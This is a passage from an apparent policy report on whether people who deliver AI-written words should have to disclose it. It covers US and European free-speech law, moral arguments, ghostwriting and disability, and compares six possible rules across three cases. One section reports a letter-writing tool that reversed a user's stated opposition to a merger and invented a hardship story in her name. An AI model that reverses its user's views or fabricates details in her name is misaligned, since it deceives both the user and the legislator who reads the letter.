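A district court's ruling does not bind other judges. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, shows that California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. But the briefs it describes concern a companion law on online platforms, AB 2655. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political committee accused of breaking a new deepfake election law.

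### Would a duty in case C survive?

Suppose a state required supporters to add "AI wrote this letter" before sending it to a legislator. The state could distinguish this law from AB 2839 because the new law would not ban any letters, would favour no side and would require only four words. Unlike Ohio's law in *McIntyre*, it would not force anyone to reveal a name. The state could also argue that legislators treat letters as evidence of how strongly voters feel, and that mass-produced letters distort that evidence.

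The supporters have the stronger case. Writing to a legislator about a bill is core political speech, and the Constitution separately protects the right to petition the government. Under *Riley*, the state cannot defend the label merely by arguing that it is factual. The label might also lead a legislator to dismiss a sincere letter from someone who writes poorly in English and used AI for help.

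Most importantly, the state has less restrictive options. It could prohibit people from sending letters in others' names without permission, as California's SB 1159 does for engagement with government agencies. Legislators' staff could also contact the senders. A judge who followed Mendez's reasoning would ask why those measures were not enough, so the label requirement would probably fail.

A duty on the advocacy group to disclose its own role would have a better chance. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required lobbyists to register and report their spending, and interpreted it to include pressure on Congress through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". Under a similar law, the legislator would learn who organised and paid for the letters.

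### Does AI authorship weaken the speaker's rights?

A state might argue that words from a machine deserve less constitutional protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this argument in its analysis of AB 410. It drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 social-media case, that protection may weaken as an AI system's decisions become further removed from any person's choices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that chatbots can carry human speech and that requiring all of them to make disclosures, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment.

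The committee's argument was strongest for bots that act without human oversight, and it does little to justify a disclosure duty for AI-scripted speech. A supporter who reads an AI-written letter, agrees with it and signs it has made the kind of choice that Barrett thought the Constitution protects. The one-click worker who approves replies without reading them is a closer case, because he has hardly chosen to say anything. But he is speaking for a business, so the state could rely on the more lenient *Zauderer* test anyway.

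### Federal efforts to override state laws

A state duty that survived a free-speech challenge could still conflict with federal policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order asked the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

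An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override since, and states have kept legislating.

A duty's wording could affect how vulnerable it is to any future override. A law requiring "AI deployers" to disclose AI-written scripts would be an obvious target. A telemarketing rule might escape if it required sellers to disclose whenever someone or something else is composing the caller's answers live, because it would also cover a human supervisor who whispered lines into the worker's headset. General deception law would probably remain, and DLA Piper expects it to continue whatever happens to the AI-specific state laws.

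### Freedom of expression in Europe

European courts would ask similar questions but have more room to uphold a disclosure duty. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society. Judges weigh the burden on the speaker against that aim, without the sharp US division between lenient and strict tests.

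The type of speech still matters. In *Casado Coca v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights gave national authorities wide discretion over a lawyer's advertising. Requiring a one-sentence disclosure on a sales call is much milder than the advertising ban Spain enforced against the lawyer, so a duty in case A would probably survive.

The European Court of Human Rights gives governments less freedom to restrict political speech than other speech. But in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, partly because Parliament had examined the alternatives carefully. Requiring a label on AI-written letters to legislators would restrict speech much less than a ban. But a government would still have to explain why it needed to burden every constituent who used AI instead of requiring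 advocacy groups to identify themselves.

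## Should human speakers have to disclose AI authorship?

A legal duty of disclosure for everyone who delivers AI-written words would be hard to justify. It would burden people who have good reasons to use AI and often give listeners information they could not use. Narrower rules are easier to justify, especially for sales calls in which workers recite answers they could not have given themselves, and for letters sent in the names of people who never agreed to them.

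### What listeners infer from words

The main moral argument for disclosure is that people treat words as evidence about whoever delivers them. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) compares two examples. In one, a colleague praises the clarity of your meeting notes, which AI tidied. In the other, your mother's best friend gives a eulogy at your mother's funeral, and you later discover that AI wrote it.

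The notes don't show the colleague that you can write clearly, and the eulogy doesn't show you that the friend loved your mother, though both may be true. Sahebi and Montefiore consider not disclosing the AI use deceptive in either case. They think it is permissible for the notes, which are trivial enough, but that people ought to disclose AI use in non-trivial cases. Even then, a friend too grief-stricken to write anything in time might have a good enough excuse.

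The customer in case A similarly infers from a quick, confident answer about flood cover that the worker knows the product. He may know it, but the answer isn't evidence that he does, and she may go on to trust him when the tool is wrong. In case B, the client loses little by assuming that the salesperson wrote a price list herself, but rather more by assuming that she wrote an apology.

One reply is that audiences may care less than this argument suggests. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people about imagined pieces of writing, from either the reader's or the writer's point of view. The writer's effort had no significant effect on whether people thought disclosure was necessary. Nakano and colleagues found that readers mentioned a lack of effort when explaining why they thought less of an author, so people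 may dislike low effort without thinking that writers must disclose it.

Other details mattered more to the people Fang and colleagues asked. Disclosure seemed more necessary when the writer could not have replaced AI's contribution with her own work, and when AI's text went directly into the final version. Both are true of case A if the worker doesn't know the answers he reads out. (The study covered texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories, so applying it to a phone call is a guess.)

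Readers also wanted disclosure more than writers did. When writers let AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure was more necessary, while writers thought it was less necessary. If the decision is left to writers, they are therefore likely to withhold disclosure in the cases where readers most want it.

### Steering many speakers at once

A second argument for a disclosure duty is that one AI system can influence what thousands of people say. Antell (2026), in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, describes a real version of case C. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities offered to help Californians write to the state's attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Antell, who works on documentaries and opposed the merger, typed 14 words thanking the attorney general for trying to block it.

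The site produced a letter with her name on it, ready to send. It described a painful search for work, which she had never mentioned, and urged the attorney general to drop his opposition.

Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company that supplies its software, calls such letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. The site lets people review a letter before sending it. Antell replies that a system whose conclusion seems fixed in advance is assisting a client, not the writer. She opposes the campaign and ran only one test, so her result can't show how often the software reverses someone's view, but it does show how one system could push many letters towards the same conclusion while giving each a different life story.

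Even without AI, a marketing department can give 4,000 call-centre workers the same lines. Labelling AI-written messages also does little about mass scripting. A legislator who sees "drafted with AI" on 500 letters can't tell whether 500 people used their own chatbots or one group produced them all. Concern about scale is a better reason to identify the organiser, or to let a regulator inspect the system's instructions, than to label each message.

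### Avoiding rules for machines

Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that political campaigns now text voters with bots that imitate a candidate's style and personalise each message. If a law required those bots to identify themselves, a campaign could pay someone to press "send" on every reply and then argue that the voter was dealing with a person, even though the words would be the same.

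Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues that failing to tell people they are using a chatbot diminishes their autonomy. Her essay is about conversations with machines, but its argument seems to extend to this voter. The voter is deciding how far to trust a reply, and she is mistaken about its source whether or not someone pressed a button.

The argument for extending machine-disclosure rules to human speakers is weaker when the human does more. A customer who reaches a real worker can explain something unusual about her house, appeal to his sympathy or ask him to stop reading, and he may respond. Some machine rules also have purposes that a human caller doesn't defeat, such as limiting the number of robocalls. So the argument is convincing for the worker who approves each message with one click and barely reads it. A legislature could treat his chats as conversations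 with a machine without imposing a new duty on workers who take a real part in the conversation.

### Taking responsibility

Opponents of a disclosure duty can argue that speakers are responsible for the words they adopt, whoever wrote them. The philosopher Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the journal *Ethics*, takes a similar view of academic papers. According to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, he holds that AI tools cannot be authors because authors must be able to take moral and legal responsibility for their work. If responsibility is what makes someone an author, it may matter less who chose the phrasing, though Portmore was not arguing against disclosure.

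California applied the same idea to lawyers in September 2026, with a new law that stops them from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The human-review exemptions in EU and Californian law also rely on someone taking responsibility for the text.

This works well for factual claims but badly for sincerity. A customer who hears a false claim has a complaint against the firm whoever wrote it, but a client who receives an apology nobody meant has no false fact to complain about. It also asks too much of the worker in case A, who often can't check a line before reading it, so only the firm can realistically take responsibility for what he says.

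### Labels on everything

In *Why AI Disclosure Matters at Every Level*, Walther calls disclosure a pressing business imperative. Her first example, a marketing executive who uses AI to draft a client proposal, is nearly the same as case B.

If a law required a label on every AI-drafted message, clients would soon see the label very often. Suppose a client receives 100 emails in a week and AI drafted 80 of them. The senders checked 60 of those carefully and sent the other 20 without reading them. All 80 carry the same label, so the client can't use it to tell which 20 he should worry about. A more specific label, such as "AI drafted this and I checked it", would help if everyone used it honestly. But a sender who doesn't read an email before sending it may not notice that it carries this label.

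A disclosure is more informative when listeners don't expect AI. Few customers on a sales call are likely to suspect that software is writing the worker's words, so telling them would change what they believe. The objection that disclosure is uninformative is therefore much stronger against a universal duty than against one limited to such calls.

### Disability and second languages

Research that Nakano and colleagues cite suggests that AI drafting particularly helps people with language barriers or weaker writing skills to communicate. Suppose a constituent with dyslexia and his neighbour both want to write to their legislator. Under a universal duty to disclose, the neighbour could avoid the label by spending an hour writing her letter herself. The constituent might not be able to, so he would more often suffer the loss of trust that disclosure can cause. A salesperson who works in her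 second language would face the same problem with every email.

When it considered SB 1159, California's law on AI and public participation, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished fraud from AI use by people whose disabilities would otherwise prevent them from taking part. The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, expressly protects the use of assistive technology.

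A disclosure law could similarly exempt people who use AI because of a disability. But the exemption would not help the second-language speaker, and the constituent with dyslexia might have to reveal his condition if an official asked why his letter had no label. Oakland Privacy raised a related concern about SB 1159. People may comment at local government meetings in California under an alias, and checks for AI could intrude on that privacy.

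A more precise disclosure, such as "AI corrected my English", might reduce the stigma, since readers seem to mind light AI use less. Placing the duty on organisations would do more, because a firm can announce that all its staff use an AI tool without revealing which worker needs it most.

### Is it the same as ghostwriting?

Speechwriters, secretaries and call-script writers have long written for other people, usually without disclosure. If audiences accept that, requiring disclosure only when the writer is a machine may seem inconsistent.

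Audiences have never fully accepted ghostwriting, though. Fortune (2026) describes more than a century of debate about it and a "persistent discomfort" with it. *Ghostwritten speeches* describes a long controversy among scholars of speech communication, much of it about ethics. Books often partly disclose a ghostwriter's involvement. According to USC Dornsife, the ghostwriter's name typically appears somewhere, perhaps as a "friend" or "consultant" in the acknowledgments.

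The scale at which AI can supply people's words is less new than it looks. One speechwriter can serve only a few politicians, but form letters and call scripts have long reached thousands of people. AI can vary the wording of each message, so a legislator's assistant may no longer recognise a mass campaign by its repeated phrases.

Real-time adaptation is a bigger change. A speechwriter finishes before the speech begins, and if someone in the audience asks a hard question, the politician has to answer it herself. Listeners can learn a lot from how well she does. In case A the tool hears the customer's objection and writes the answer to that as well, so her follow-up questions no longer test what the worker knows. (An aide whispering into a politician's earpiece would have the same effect, and voters would probably object to that too.)

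The speaker may also understand AI-written words less well. ProRhetoric's *A speechwriter is not a tool* describes a good speechwriter as someone who knows the speaker's views and style and writes what they believe the speaker should say to that audience on that occasion. The speaker can ask for another draft. A minister who works through three AI drafts with an adviser may understand her speech just as well, but one who first sees a human-written speech on the teleprompter may not understand it at all. The worker in case A has no drafting stage to help him learn what he will say.

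Audiences' expectations vary most of all. Voters know that ministers have speechwriters, and customers know that call centres have scripts. Mourners expect a friend who gives a eulogy to have written it, so a secret human ghostwriter would trouble them too. What people expect of AI may also change. Sahebi and Montefiore think that whether undisclosed use is trivial depends on social norms. If most people come to assume that business email starts as an AI draft, failing to disclose AI use in case B will mislead fewer clients.

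The ghostwriting comparison therefore fits the minister's prepared speech and routine email. It fits case A poorly because of the live adaptation and the worker's limited understanding. Case C is more like a form-letter campaign than ghostwriting, and the most important question there is whether the supporter agreed to the letter.

### Six possible rules

The table shows which of the three cases each rule would reach.

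| Rule | A: pitch read aloud | B: email to a client | C: letter to a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone discloses AI authorship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workers disclose live AI scripts in sales | Yes | No | No |
| Speakers answer truthfully if asked | If the customer asks | If the client asks | If the legislator's staff ask |
| The organisation gives notice | Yes | If the firm knows about the AI | If the rule covers advocacy groups |
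| Nobody sends words in a person's name without consent | No | No | Only unauthorised letters |
| Organisations keep records for regulators | Yes | Only for accounts the firm controls | Only for the group's own system |

**Universal disclosure** has the widest reach, but no prominent legal proposal appears to go this far. Walther writes mainly about good practice, and Sahebi and Montefiore make a moral argument with exceptions. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2412*, California imposes a similar duty on its own agencies, which must include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits. An agency can add the disclaimer to its templates once, but a constituent would have to learn that the rule exists and decide whether her letter contains enough AI text to count. A universal rule would also penalise honest people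 and face serious constitutional problems in case C. Even with full compliance, the legislator would not know whether the constituent had read the letter.

**A rule for live sales scripts** would target the case where the moral arguments are strongest. The nearest proposal is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, though it may not cover case A. Senator Justice (2025), one of its sponsors, said the aim is to tell callers when they are talking to an AI bot. The Communications Workers of America, a union that supports the bill, complains that companies use AI to "deskill and speed up work", according to Senator Gallego's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Reciting lines from a screen is a good example of deskilled work, but the union does not mention AI scripts in its statement.

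Mitchell (2025) reports in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts warn the bill could create more problems than it solves. Even a five-second disclosure would take about 14 hours of staff time a day at a firm handling 10,000 daily calls, and some customers would hang up. A firm could also avoid the rule by having AI write 500 answers overnight for workers to look up during calls. Customers would still hear AI-written words, though the firm would have had time to check them.

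**A duty to answer truthfully if asked** would be easy to meet and would require nothing of most people. Utah's law includes such a duty, but only for questions about whether the customer is dealing with a human or with AI. A duty covering authorship would apply to questions such as "Is AI writing your answers?" The firm would have to tell its workers the truth about the tool and stop the tool from drafting a denial. But people seldom ask about something they don't suspect, which would limit the duty's effect. For private letters, the law could let people decline to answer, so that the constituent with dyslexia would not have to explain himself.

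**Notice by the organisation** would spare the worker from having to undermine his own pitch at the start. California's AB 1609 already makes large businesses, not individual workers, responsible for disclosing their customer-service chatbots. In case A, the organisation could play a recorded message such as "Our staff read out answers that an AI system writes." Many firms would prefer "We may use AI to improve our service", from which customers would learn almost nothing, so the rule would have to specify the wording. The rule would not cover a salesperson who uses her own chatbot account. In case C, the group would tell the legislator that it had supplied the letters, which would also address the worry about scale.

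**A ban on using people's names without consent** has the clearest supporters. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote SB 1159, argued in a press release that the bill would protect the voices of real Californians from interest groups with "expensive bot armies". In Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the group's campaigner Dylan Plummer said that submitting AI-written comments in people's names without their consent "is not public participation".

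Klink, the consultant behind the Los Angeles air-quality campaign, said the campaign had made it easy for constituents to voice their concerns, according to Government Technology. That defence is compatible with a consent rule if the constituents really agreed. An honest group would mainly have to keep proof of consent, and people who rely on AI to write would lose nothing.

The ban does not cover supporters who agree to a letter without reading it closely. If someone in Antell's position had typed a few words, skimmed the draft and pressed "send", the attorney general would have received a letter that its sender had authorised but did not believe. A stricter rule could require the group to show each supporter the final text and get her approval, but it could not make her read carefully. SB 1159's ban also applies only when someone uses AI to make the false representation, so other laws would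 have to cover letters forged by hand.

**Record-keeping** is the best response to one system influencing what many speakers say. From the logs, a regulator could learn that a tool had prompted 4,000 workers to play down the same exclusion in an insurance policy, which no customer could discover from a label. But record-keeping would not inform listeners, so it does not help a customer who wants to know how much the worker understands. The firm would have to pay for storage and protect recordings of what customers said, and the regulator would need staff to read the logs.
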